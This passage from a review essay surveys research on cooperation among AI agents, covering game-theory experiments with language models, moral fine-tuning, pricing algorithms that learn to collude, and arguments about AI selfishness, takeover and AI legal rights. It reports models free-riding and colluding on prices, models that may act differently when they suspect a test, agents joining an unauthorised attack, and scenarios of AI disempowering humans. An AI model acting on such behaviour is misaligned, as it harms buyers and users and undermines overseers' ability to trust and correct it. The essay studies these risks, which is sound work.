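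If every prison sentence were ten times as long, a bonus of 1 would no longer keep the prisoners silent, so the designer has to know how much is at stake each time. The repaired player also stays silent when its partner testifies, which makes it as exploitable as the unconditionally moral agents in Tennant and colleagues' experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more careful version based on Kavka's distinction between offensive and defensive violations of an agreement. An agent should feel guilty for betraying a partner who has kept the agreement, but not for refusing to keep it with a partner who has already broken it. If testifying carried a penalty of 2 only against a silent partner, each prisoner would do best to stay silent with a silent partner and to testify against one who testifies. This protects them better, but it turns the game into a stag hunt, in which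 each prisoner needs some assurance that the other will stay silent.

Kuipers also worried about effects outside the game. People who are betrayed, or who hear about a betrayal, trust others less afterwards. If many machines and companies act on models that leave out trust, each may gain a little while reducing the trust that everyone's cooperation depends on. The two prisoners' payoffs don't include this loss, so even a rule that was fair to both of them would not account for it.

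### Simulated agreements

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system should act as the people it affects would agree it should, if they could bargain freely with full information and unlimited time. An agreement counts only if each party enters it because it expects to do better than with its best alternative, and if nobody is deceived, manipulated or coerced. Since nobody can hold such a negotiation for every decision, the system should approximate its result, using more effort when more is at stake.

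The available methods differ in who does the bargaining and in what the bargain covers:

| | This particular case | How much weight each person's welfare gets | General rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People bargain** | A citizens' assembly on one question | Health bodies dividing scarce resources | A legislature |
| **The machine models their bargaining** | Simulating what each affected person would argue for | Estimating how much an act would seem to value each person | Asking what would happen if everyone followed a rule |
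| **The machine reuses earlier results** | Precedents | Stored weights, equal by default | Stored rules |

Ordinary training on human ratings is a use of precedent, because it teaches a model to imitate judgments on similar cases. Loke's question is close to asking what would happen if everyone followed a rule. Levine and colleagues therefore treat several rival theories as quicker ways to reach the same answer. They also report that simple prompting can encourage a model to choose a method that suits the case, balancing effort against accuracy.

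To choose a method, they suggest maximising the expected value of

product of everyone's gains − cost of the method.

Suppose that a stored rule would lead Ann's and Ben's machine to X with no effort, while simulating a negotiation would lead it to Y. The products are 20 and 27, so the simulation is worth running if it takes less than 7 units of effort. If Ben's payoffs are again multiplied by ten, the products become 200 and 270, and the simulation is worth up to 70 units, even though nobody's situation has changed. Nash's rule doesn't depend on the scale of the payoffs, but subtracting effort from the product makes the result depend on it. Using percentages would help, since Y's product is 35 per cent higher than X's on either scale, but somebody would then have to decide how much effort a 35 per cent improvement is worth. The formula also needs a condition that nobody loses, because two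 losses multiply to a positive number. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their proposal precise. They add that much of the proposal would still hold under a different view of what an agreement should achieve, including views that reject comparing people's welfare.

The machine also has to know who the parties are. Suppose Ann and Ben's neighbour Cal would gain 3 from X, 1 from Y and 4 from Z. With Cal included, the products are 60, 27 and 96, so the fair outcome moves from Y to Z. Levine and colleagues count everyone the decision affects, which is generous but leaves the machine to judge how far the decision's effects reach. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) discusses an easily forgotten party, the company that provides the AI and shapes its dealings with the user.

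They also give a reason to doubt that one rule could suit every case. Behaviour that is cooperative between friends may not be cooperative between a boss and an employee. In their example, a user tells a chatbot about feeling lonely and depressed, and the chatbot changes the subject and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This might be appropriate for a maths tutor, but it would be a serious failure for a wellness app. A contractualist could plausibly reply that people would agree on different rules for tutors and for wellness apps, but then the machine has to know which relationship it is in before it can simulate the agreement.

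The disagreement point causes the most trouble, because the machine has to estimate it. In the example with Ann and Ben alone, Nash's choice changes from Y to X once Ann's payoff without an agreement exceeds 2.8. Ann, or an assistant loyal to her, therefore gains by convincing the machine that her payoff is above that level. The ban on coercion covers threats made during the bargaining, but Ann's position may rest on something she took from Ben years before. Ben could dispute her figures or bring up the past in a real negotiation, but in a simulated one he can do so only if the designers let him see the figures and object.

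## 2023 to 2026: language-model agents in games of cooperation

A large language model already has tendencies before anyone gives it a reward function or a rule of fairness. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast body of human writing, which includes accounts of people keeping promises and cheating their partners, as well as explanations of the prisoner's dilemma. They then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, usually without deciding directly how cooperative the model should be. Companies now use such models as agents that negotiate and buy things for customers, so researchers have begun to measure how the models behave in mixed-motive games and to test whether further training can change that behavior.

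### Ten rounds with GPT-4

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played 144 different two-player games against one another, for ten rounds each. The prompt described the payoffs in words, listed the earlier moves and labelled the options F and J, so that a word such as "cooperate" could not influence the answer.

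GPT-4 scored well in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly by defecting. When a program defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Renaming the options, changing their order or replacing points with dollars made no difference. GPT-4 also defected in all ten rounds when it was told in advance exactly what the program would do. If only points matter, that is the best strategy against a program that will keep cooperating regardless of how GPT-4 plays.

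This behaviour changed when the prompt included one extra sentence saying that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. GPT-4 then started cooperating again in the third round. Its apparent unwillingness to forgive therefore depended partly on the original prompt not mentioning mistakes. People also forgive more readily when they know that a partner can make mistakes.

GPT-4 did worse in games where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, as when a couple chooses between football and the ballet. People often solve this problem by taking turns. GPT-4 did not adapt to a partner that took turns, even though it could predict the partner's moves. It did better when the researchers had it state its prediction before choosing its own move.

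A prompt can also assign a model a character. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) told GPT-3.5 to play as an altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish person. It followed these roles to some extent, most clearly in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. A cooperation rate therefore applies to a model in a particular role, and the same model may behave quite differently for a user who gives it another role.

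### Five agents and one lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left the stock never recovers. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which gives each agent 120 tons over a twelve-month run. If the group empties the lake in the first month, each agent gets only 20 tons. The paper also includes versions with a pasture and a polluted river that use the same arithmetic.

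GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models, but it kept the resource going for the full year in only 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Most of the others usually exhausted the resource in the first month or two.

Piatti and colleagues attributed most of the failures to the models' inability to work out how their catches would affect the group later. Greed is a poor explanation, because even a selfish agent with a little patience has a reason to keep fish in the lake. Communication between the agents reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and most of it was negotiation.

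The agents did significantly better when the prompt had them consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, which is close to the question Loke proposed for delivery robots. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt states that the shared resource will decrease next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount, and it gives that amount. The agents therefore don't have to calculate it themselves, so the improvement may come as much from help with arithmetic as from moral reasoning. Giving the agents only the sustainable amount, without mentioning everyone, would help to separate the two.

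Piatti and colleagues also tested how one selfish agent would affect an established group. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. With the newcomer, the fish stock survived in 5 of 15 runs, and the average catch over the year fell from 66 tons to 35. In one of the better runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to take less. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses the same simulation to study agents that can change their own rules.

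### When the moral choice costs money

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested how nine language models act when acting morally lowers their own payoff. The models played repeated games framed by a moral story, some of them prisoner's dilemmas and others public goods games. In a public goods game, players pay into a common pot that grows and is then split equally. Everyone gains if all pay, but each player does best by keeping their own money.

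In one story, the model runs an AI company and can train its product on data that violates users' privacy. Suppose 100 new customers are available each month. If both companies respect privacy, they get 50 each. If only one does, it gets 25 and its rival gets 75. If neither does, a scandal leaves 60 customers, or 30 each. In another story, two business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings truthfully. In the third, two manufacturers choose between a cheap, polluting cleaning product and a safe one.

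Against a rival that played GRIM, a company would have a selfish reason to respect privacy at any discount factor above (75 − 50)/(75 − 30), or about 0.56. But in the main experiment the other player always cooperated or always defected, whatever the model did, so cooperating never raised the model's payoff, even in the long run. The table gives each model's average cooperation rate, counting partial contributions to the pot proportionally, and how closely it copied the other player's previous move.

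| Model | Cooperation, neutral story | Cooperation, moral stories | Match with the other's last move, moral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% | 61% |
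| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 8% | 56% |

The moral stories made every model more cooperative, but Backmann and colleagues concluded that no model behaved morally throughout. Their measure is strict, because it counts cooperation as the moral choice even when the partner always defects. Tit for tat would score only a little over 50 per cent, since half of its partners always defect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 56 per cent probably includes a good deal of such reciprocity.

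Whether reciprocity excuses defection depends on the story. A partner who breaks a contract arguably releases the other from it, but a rival's misuse of data does not justify a company harming its own users. Yet most of the models cooperated most in the contract story, where retaliation is easiest to defend, and least in the privacy story. Backmann and colleagues suggest that models treat business partners better than competitors.

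All the models cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early. Rewording the prompts changed cooperation rates by an average of only 1.8 percentage points in the two models tested for this, so the results seem to reflect more than the wording of the prompts.

### Does more reasoning mean less cooperation?

Two papers in 2025 reported that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were less cooperative than ordinary ones. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models with and without reasoning from four companies. They ran each one-round game 100 times. In their public goods game, four players equally shared a pot that had been doubled, so a player got back only half of each point they contributed.

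| Models, without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: runs with cooperation | Public goods game: runs with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

Cooperation fell sharply with reasoning in OpenAI's and Google's models but only slightly in Anthropic's, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break its decision into steps. With fifteen steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 per cent. However, the content of the steps may have steered GPT-4o away from cooperating. It generated the steps itself, and in one five-step example the last was to consider uncertainty and "ensure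 self-interest".

Defecting earns a player more points in a single round, so the reasoning models arguably gave the right answer there. But Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

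This is some evidence against Hall and Waser's hope that more intelligence would bring more cooperation. The evidence is limited because the prompt described future interactions only as uncertain, so the agents had little reason to plan for ten rounds.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer public goods game, with seven agents and fifteen rounds. In each round an agent received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. It could also join a group whose members could reward one another or spend a token to take three from somebody else. Each agent earned a total of 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully, and 40 if everyone free-rode.

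The non-reasoning model Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens a round, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the experiment the game was modelled on. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 tokens, and the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4.

The paper's figures for o3-mini do not fully fit its title. OpenAI lets users set how much this model reasons, and its average contribution rose with the setting, from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 and then 12.6 at the highest. Results at the highest setting varied a great deal, so the trend may not be reliable. Average earnings fell as the setting rose. At the highest setting, the agents punished one another more relative to how much they rewarded, and earned an average of 37 tokens, less than if nobody had contributed or punished at all.

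### Newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including several released in early 2026, on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, so models still differed widely, as they had in earlier studies.

The effect of reasoning mostly did not reappear when the study compared versions of the same model with and without extended thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time with extended thinking and 39.8 per cent without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 26.5 per cent with it and 28.5 per cent without. The comparison is imperfect, because the versions without extended thinking could still write out some reasoning before they chose, but it suggests that how a company trains a model affects cooperation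 more than whether the model reasons.

The unforgiving streak that Akata and colleagues found in GPT-4 did reappear. Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated in the previous round, and how often after the partner had defected:

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | In the announced last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
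| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

The last column is the most revealing because the prompt stated that the game would end after ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro kept its cooperation rate above 54 per cent until the ninth round and then always defected. This is close to what an instrumental cooperator would do. A player using full backward induction would defect from the start, but one that thinks its partner may be a reciprocator can gain by cooperating until near the end.

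Affonso suggests that the most cooperative Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, because they often cooperate when nobody can punish them afterwards. But tit for tat, a rule with no values, also cooperates in the last round if its partner cooperated in the round before. Affonso similarly acknowledges that these models may not apply backward induction to the choice.

The figures for individual models should be treated with some caution. The largest models played each game only once against each opponent, and their opponents were all fixed programs, whereas the smaller models also played one another. A reciprocating model's cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponents, so the two groups' rates are not strictly comparable. The paper also reports a total of 51,906 trials, but the counts for the study's two parts add up to about 57,900.

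A company's next model may not cooperate as often as its last one. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 per cent, while Google's Flash models went from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several generations. Updating the model behind a negotiating agent might therefore unintentionally change how the agent treats business partners. For the same reason, these results are a poor guide to models released since.

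### Training with moral rewards

If ordinary training can shift cooperation this much by accident, a developer might be able to shift it on purpose. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small Google model with about two billion parameters, by having it play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used the kind of moral rewards they had earlier given to simple learning agents. Their prompts did not name the game and used neutral labels, so that the model could not easily repeat a memorised answer.

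The deontological reward again penalised betraying a cooperator, and the utilitarian reward was again the sum of both players' payoffs. Some of the strategies the model learned carried over to other two-player games. Moral rewards could also make the model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned by training on its own payoff.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned anything general. The prisoner's dilemma cannot settle this, because under the standard payoffs a model that maximises the players' total payoff and a model that always cooperates make the same choices. Testing the model on games where those choices differ would show which rule it had learned. For example, if the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rose from 5 to 7, a utilitarian model would defect against a cooperator to get the larger total.

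The success in unlearning selfishness is encouraging, but retraining could probably also make a cooperative agent selfish. An owner who loses money because an agent is too trusting could retrain it on profit. Owners have a reason to do so, since a selfish agent exploited both the utilitarian and the deontological learner in every run of the earlier experiments.

### Training on selfish and Kantian choices

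Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o on worked examples instead of rewards. Before this training, they compared the model with 112 people in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves before the other. The people cooperated 30 per cent of the time when moving first and 31 per cent when replying to cooperation. GPT-4o cooperated 97 and 98 per cent of the time, respectively, and hardly reacted when the payoffs changed. Two of OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated.

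GPT-4o's choices under one set of payoffs suggest that its generosity is not Kantian, although it looks that way. Players received 90 for betraying a cooperator, 45 for mutual cooperation, 15 for mutual defection and 10 for being betrayed. If everyone cooperates when moving first and defects when moving second, a player with an even chance of either role averages (10 + 90)/2 = 50, more than the 45 from everyone cooperating in both roles. A strict Kantian, who chooses the plan that would work best if everyone followed it, should therefore defect as second mover, but GPT-4o cooperated 90 per cent of the time.

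Lu and colleagues also fitted a formula that combines envy, guilt and the Kantian moral weight from *homo moralis*. GPT-4o's guilt weight was 0.61, against 0.24 for people. At that weight, guilt over finishing 80 ahead lowers the value of betrayal from 90 to about 41, just below the 45 for cooperating. GPT-4o's Kantian weight was 0.05, half the human figure. Lu and colleagues treat these weights as a summary of the model's choices and do not claim to have found real guilt inside it.

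They then calculated what a purely selfish agent and a *homo moralis* would do in such games, wrote out the reasoning, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the results. Each copy acted more consistently with its assigned preferences than the original had. The training also affected answers about self-driving cars. Both copies approved of cars that save the most lives, but the selfish one was less willing to buy such a car when its family would be the passengers. The *homo moralis* copy's answer did not depend on who the passengers were. The copies also set different prices when they played competing sellers.

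This is better evidence of a general change than success in another small game, because none of the training examples were about cars, but it is still a stated preference about an imaginary purchase. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) takes a related approach, with written principles instead of payoffs. It uses general safety tests to compare models trained on consequentialist, Kantian and virtue-ethics constitutions.

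### What a cooperative move shows

All these tests depend on the model valuing the points. Payoffs are supposed to reflect the agent's own goals, but a language model gains nothing from points in a prompt. When Lu and colleagues raised the value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000, GPT-4o's choices did not change. If a model doesn't value the points, it sacrifices nothing by cooperating, so it doesn't face a real prisoner's dilemma.

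Another problem is that a model trained on thousands of accounts of the prisoner's dilemma may recognise its payoffs even when neutral labels hide its name. In Li and Shirado's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, yet it gave away 28 per cent of its money in the dictator game, where the recipient could do nothing in return. This pattern would be odd for a selfish agent, but the model may have been reproducing accounts of each game from its training data. Defection is the textbook answer to the first two games, and people give roughly 28 per cent on average in the dictator game.

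The setting of a game can affect cooperation more than its payoffs do. Phelps and Russell describe an experiment by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari in which GPT-4 always or nearly always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma between friends, but hardly ever did when the same game involved business leaders or colleagues competing for promotion. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that, in some conditions, GPT-4o tended to cooperate more when prompted in French than in Arabic or Mandarin. Paraphrasing had only a small effect in Backmann and colleagues' study, which is consistent with these results because their paraphrases kept the same story and relationship.

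A model may also recognise that it is being tested and give the answer it expects researchers to approve of. Unlike a memorised answer, this could mislead them about how the model will behave when deployed.

Even a model that sincerely tries to cooperate has shown only part of what morality requires. It gets the people involved, the options and their outcomes from the prompt, but outside experiments an agent has to notice these things for itself. Cooperation can also be wrong, since the same payoffs can describe two companies that agree to pollute less or two that agree to overcharge their customers.

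### A test that separates the motives

A better experiment would give the model something to lose. Suppose that two agents have separate programming jobs and draw on the same limited computing time. Each can share the time or keep it, and the amounts are such that the number of tasks each finishes matches the standard payoffs. The prompt describes ordinary work and never mentions a game. The researchers then change one feature of the situation at a time:

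| Situation | Instrumental cooperator | Committed cooperator | Intrinsic cooperator | Habit of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many rounds with no known end | Shares | Shares | Shares | Shares |
| One round; the other agent has inspected the model and already shared | Keeps | Shares | Shares | Shares |
| One round; the other agent can neither inspect the model nor respond | Keeps | Keeps | Shares | Shares |
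| As above, but the other agent has finished its job and has no use for the time | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Shares |

Nearly everyone shares in the first situation, so researchers learn little from it. In the second, the other agent could inspect the model by running a copy of it on the same choice many times. Researchers would have the other agent share regardless of what it found, so that even an untrustworthy model could betray it. With no future rounds to protect, the instrumental cooperator keeps the time for itself, while the committed cooperator still shares.

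In the third situation a visible disposition brings no advantage, and only a model that cares about the other agent's success, or one that shares out of habit, has a reason to share. The fourth separates these two, since the time no longer does the other agent any good. (A model that valued the act of sharing itself, rather than its effects, would still look like a creature of habit.)

The same experiment could measure how much weight a model gives to another agent's tasks. Suppose that sharing lets each agent finish 3 tasks, while keeping the time lets the model finish T tasks and the other agent none. If the model gives its own tasks a weight of 1 and the other agent's a weight of w, sharing is worth 3 + 3w and keeping the time is worth T, so the model should stop sharing when T exceeds 3 + 3w. Switching at T = 5 implies a weight of about 0.67, and switching at T = 6 implies a weight of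 1, the same as for its own tasks. If the model's choice never changes as T rises, it is probably following a rule.

None of the studies above combined these conditions, though Affonso's announced last round comes close to the second. The design also has a weakness that gets worse as models improve. An instrumental cooperator that suspected a test and wanted its developers to trust it later would act just like an intrinsic cooperator, sharing in the first three situations and keeping the time in the fourth.

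## 2020 to 2026: people whom cooperating machines can harm or ignore

A machine that cooperates reliably and from the best motives can still harm people who are not its partners. Suppose two shops together sell 22 of the same item a day at cost. Both then raise the price by 1, and sales fall to 8 a day, 4 at each shop. Each shop now makes a profit of 4, so together they gain 8. The buyers lose about 15 in total, because they pay 8 more for the items they still buy and lose about 7 on the 14 purchases they give up, an average of 0.5 each.

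Either shop could win most of the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the shops are roughly in a prisoner's dilemma, and keeping the price up is the cooperative move. Cooperation of this kind is collusion, and patient sellers can sustain it with the same threats that sustain any other cooperation in a repeated game.

Many moral rules designed for two players would not prevent this collusion. The utilitarian reward that Tennant and colleagues gave their agents is the sum of both players' payoffs, which is 8 at the high price and 0 at the low one. Loke's question, about what action one would want all of us to take, also favors the high price if "us" means the sellers. The answer changes only when the buyers count. If a seller gives its own profit a weight of 1 and everyone else's gains and losses a weight of w, the high price is worth 4 + 4w − 15w to that seller. It therefore refuses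 to collude when w is above 4/11, or about 0.36.

### Programs that learn to keep prices up

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues tested whether pricing programs would learn to collude if nobody told them to. Two Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Each learned from its own profit and saw only the previous round's prices, and they had no other way to communicate. The competitive price was about 1.47, and the price that maximized joint profit was about 1.92. The programs usually settled on prices between the two, and earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit possible with perfect collusion.

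High prices alone do not show collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back. This punishment nearly always made the original cut unprofitable. The programs had learned, by trial and error, a strategy like GRIM but more forgiving. The effect was weaker with more sellers but did not disappear. The share of the extra profit fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 with three and 56 with four.

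The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than would be practical for a shop, although a company could train its program in a simulation first. Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and inferred from their price changes which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only after both had apparently adopted it.

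Language models need much less practice. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. The agents charged more than the competitive price under both main prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. Prices were lower when the prompt reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents' written plans often expressed a wish to avoid a price war. That year Ryan Lin and colleagues also reported that language-model agents selling several products could divide a market between them, each concentrating on a different product.

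Competition authorities usually have to show that sellers made an agreement, and it is hard to say that two programs have made one if each has merely learned to predict retaliation. Some remedies for mistrust could make the problem worse, since programs that read each other's code can use it to cooperate in a cartel as easily as in an honest exchange. The danger also extends beyond prices. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that several hundred AI agents had joined in an attack that nobody had authorised.

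Buyers in a cartel's market still have money that the sellers want. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, warns that people could lose even that. Studying cooperation between machines without considering where humans fit in may make "runaway economies" more likely, in which AI systems cooperate well with one another and people have no part.

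### Why altruism might stop at other machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that evolution probably won't make machines altruistic towards people, even though it has made people and some other animals altruistic. He reasoned that companies and governments will copy the AIs that work best for them, and that an AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The less scrupulous design therefore tends to spread. Hendrycks calls such AIs selfish, but he means only that they behave in ways that spread their own design at others' expense, whether or not they intend harm.

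He asked whether each of the usual explanations of altruism would apply to how AIs treat humans. Reciprocity works between parties who can repay each other, and he expects highly capable AIs to gain little from our help. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for much the same reason. A reputation for helpfulness is most useful among agents whose help is worth having, so AIs would have more reason to care about their reputation among other AIs than among humans.

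Kinship looks even less promising. Biologists hold that a gene for helping relatives can spread when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper.

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene that makes its carrier give up 1 unit of fitness to bring a sibling 3 units can spread, because half of 3 is more than 1. By analogy, an AI has a relatedness of 1 to an exact copy of itself and 0 to a human. Selection of this kind would favour AIs that help their copies whenever the copies gain more than the helpers lose. It would never favour helping people, however much they stood to gain. Hendrycks remarks that we are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

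Competition between groups can also favour altruism, since a group whose members help one another may defeat one whose members don't. But AIs would gain from having humans in their group only if humans made it stronger. Members who are loyal to one another can also be cruel to outsiders, as chimpanzees are.

Like Dung, Hendrycks doubts that greater intelligence would reliably make AIs moral. He adds that even an AI with sincere moral beliefs could be dangerous. A utilitarian AI might conclude that machines could produce more happiness than we do with the space and energy we use.

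The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI development is so far closer to domestication than to natural selection. Companies choose which models to copy, and they can choose obedient ones, much as breeders choose docile animals. This is a good objection to the claim that competition alone makes AIs selfish. But customers who would reject an assistant that cheated them might not mind one that cheated somebody else. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.

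Hendrycks has more hope for well-designed incentives, a built-in conscience, and institutions in which many agents band together against any agent that tries to dominate the others. Such an institution could include human regulators and a coalition of AIs. But people would have to make sure that a coalition strong enough to stop a dangerous AI did not collude against them.

### Three conditions for the worst outcome

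Thompson is more optimistic, even about a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. He argues that the worst outcome for humanity can happen only if people have no credible way to punish the machine and nowhere to go, and the machine also gives little weight to the future.

**No credible punishment.** Suppose the machine wants zinc that people own. Buying it is worth 3 to the machine, stealing it unpunished is worth 5, and stealing it and being punished is worth −2. The machine buys the zinc if it expects punishment. Suppose people lose 4 if they let the theft stand. If they would lose only 2 by recovering the zinc and punishing the machine, they will do so. If they would lose 6, they will put up with the theft, and a machine that foresees this will steal.

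People can currently punish an AI fairly easily because they control the electricity, computers and network access it needs. Fox and Shulman doubted that people could do this to a superintelligence, and Thompson assumes in the rest of his paper that they can't.

**No escape.** Now suppose several machines are too strong for people to punish, and each controls a different territory. A machine that steals everything gets 10 at once, but people then take much of their production elsewhere, and it gets only 2 a round. If it takes less, it gets 6 a round and people stay. Restraint is at least as good when

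δ ≥ (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

This is the formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with people's departure as the punishment. The protection works only if people have a better place to go. If every machine took everything, nobody would gain by moving. Thompson acknowledges that the machines might collude, and they would have a reason to, because competing for people reduces how much each can take. People also can't bring farmland or sunlight with them when they move.

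**An impatient machine.** If there is nowhere to go, a single dominant machine still loses something by ruining the people it lives off. Thompson takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who applied it to autocrats. Suppose people produce 100 a year if they keep all of it, and 100(1 − s) if a ruler takes a share s. The ruler then gets 100s(1 − s):

| Share the ruler takes | Output | Ruler gets | People keep |
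|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler does best by taking half of what people produce. People lose 75 so that the ruler can gain 25, but they keep 25 and survive. An impatient ruler, with a discount factor below 0.5, does better by seizing a whole year's output of 50 than by taking 25 a year, even though people then produce nothing for it.

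Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. But its patience also depends on how long it expects to stay in power. If a rival or a newer model has a 60 per cent chance of replacing it each year, and it cares only about what it gets while in power, its discount factor can't be above 0.4, and it does better to seize everything now.

Even a patient ruler restrains itself only while it needs what people produce. If it could fill the same land with its own machines and get 40 a year from them, 15 a year more than it gets from the people, it would gain by removing the people. Thompson expects the machine to leave simple work, such as making zinc, to people because of comparative advantage, but under that principle a strong machine could still take their land instead.

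In Thompson's bleakest case, the machine has one opportunity to take what people have and no interest in what they produce later. People can respond by producing only enough to live on. The machine can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, so to get any it has to pay in advance. If the zinc will be worth 10 when it arrives, and the machine could get 6 by ignoring people and doing something else, it pays as long as its discount factor for the delay is at least 0.6. People then get the full benefit of trade. This is better for them than living under the patient autocrat, although Thompson describes their position as worse.

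The argument about payment in advance leaves out threats. Slave owners did not have to buy next year's harvest from the people they enslaved, because they could hurt anyone who refused to work. Elsewhere in the paper, Thompson suggests that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what enslaved people produced. He thinks this would at least protect them from pointless cruelty.

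He also considers a self-sufficient machine that has no use for human goods but might harm people as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer it. This points to a gap in his list of conditions. If nobody can punish such a machine, it loses nothing when people leave, and its patience gives it no reason to keep them alive and productive.

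### Legal rights as a basis for trade

Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in 2024 that people would be safer if the law gave AIs certain rights. They had in mind AIs with goals of their own that are powerful but not overwhelmingly so. Their model begins without any such rights. Humanity and an AI each choose whether to attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good. For humanity, this includes switching the AI off or retraining it to have different goals. The payoffs, in thousands and with humanity's first, are those of the standard prisoner's dilemma:

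| | AI attacks | AI leaves humanity alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity attacks** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Humanity leaves the AI alone** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Both sides therefore attack. Repetition can't help here, because a side that loses for good has no later round in which to retaliate.

Salib and Goldstein would allow AIs to own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. They thought contracts were especially important. If people merely made a legal promise not to switch an AI off, they would still gain by breaking it, and the AI would know this. Contracts let both sides make many small trades, which give each a continuing reason to want the other around.

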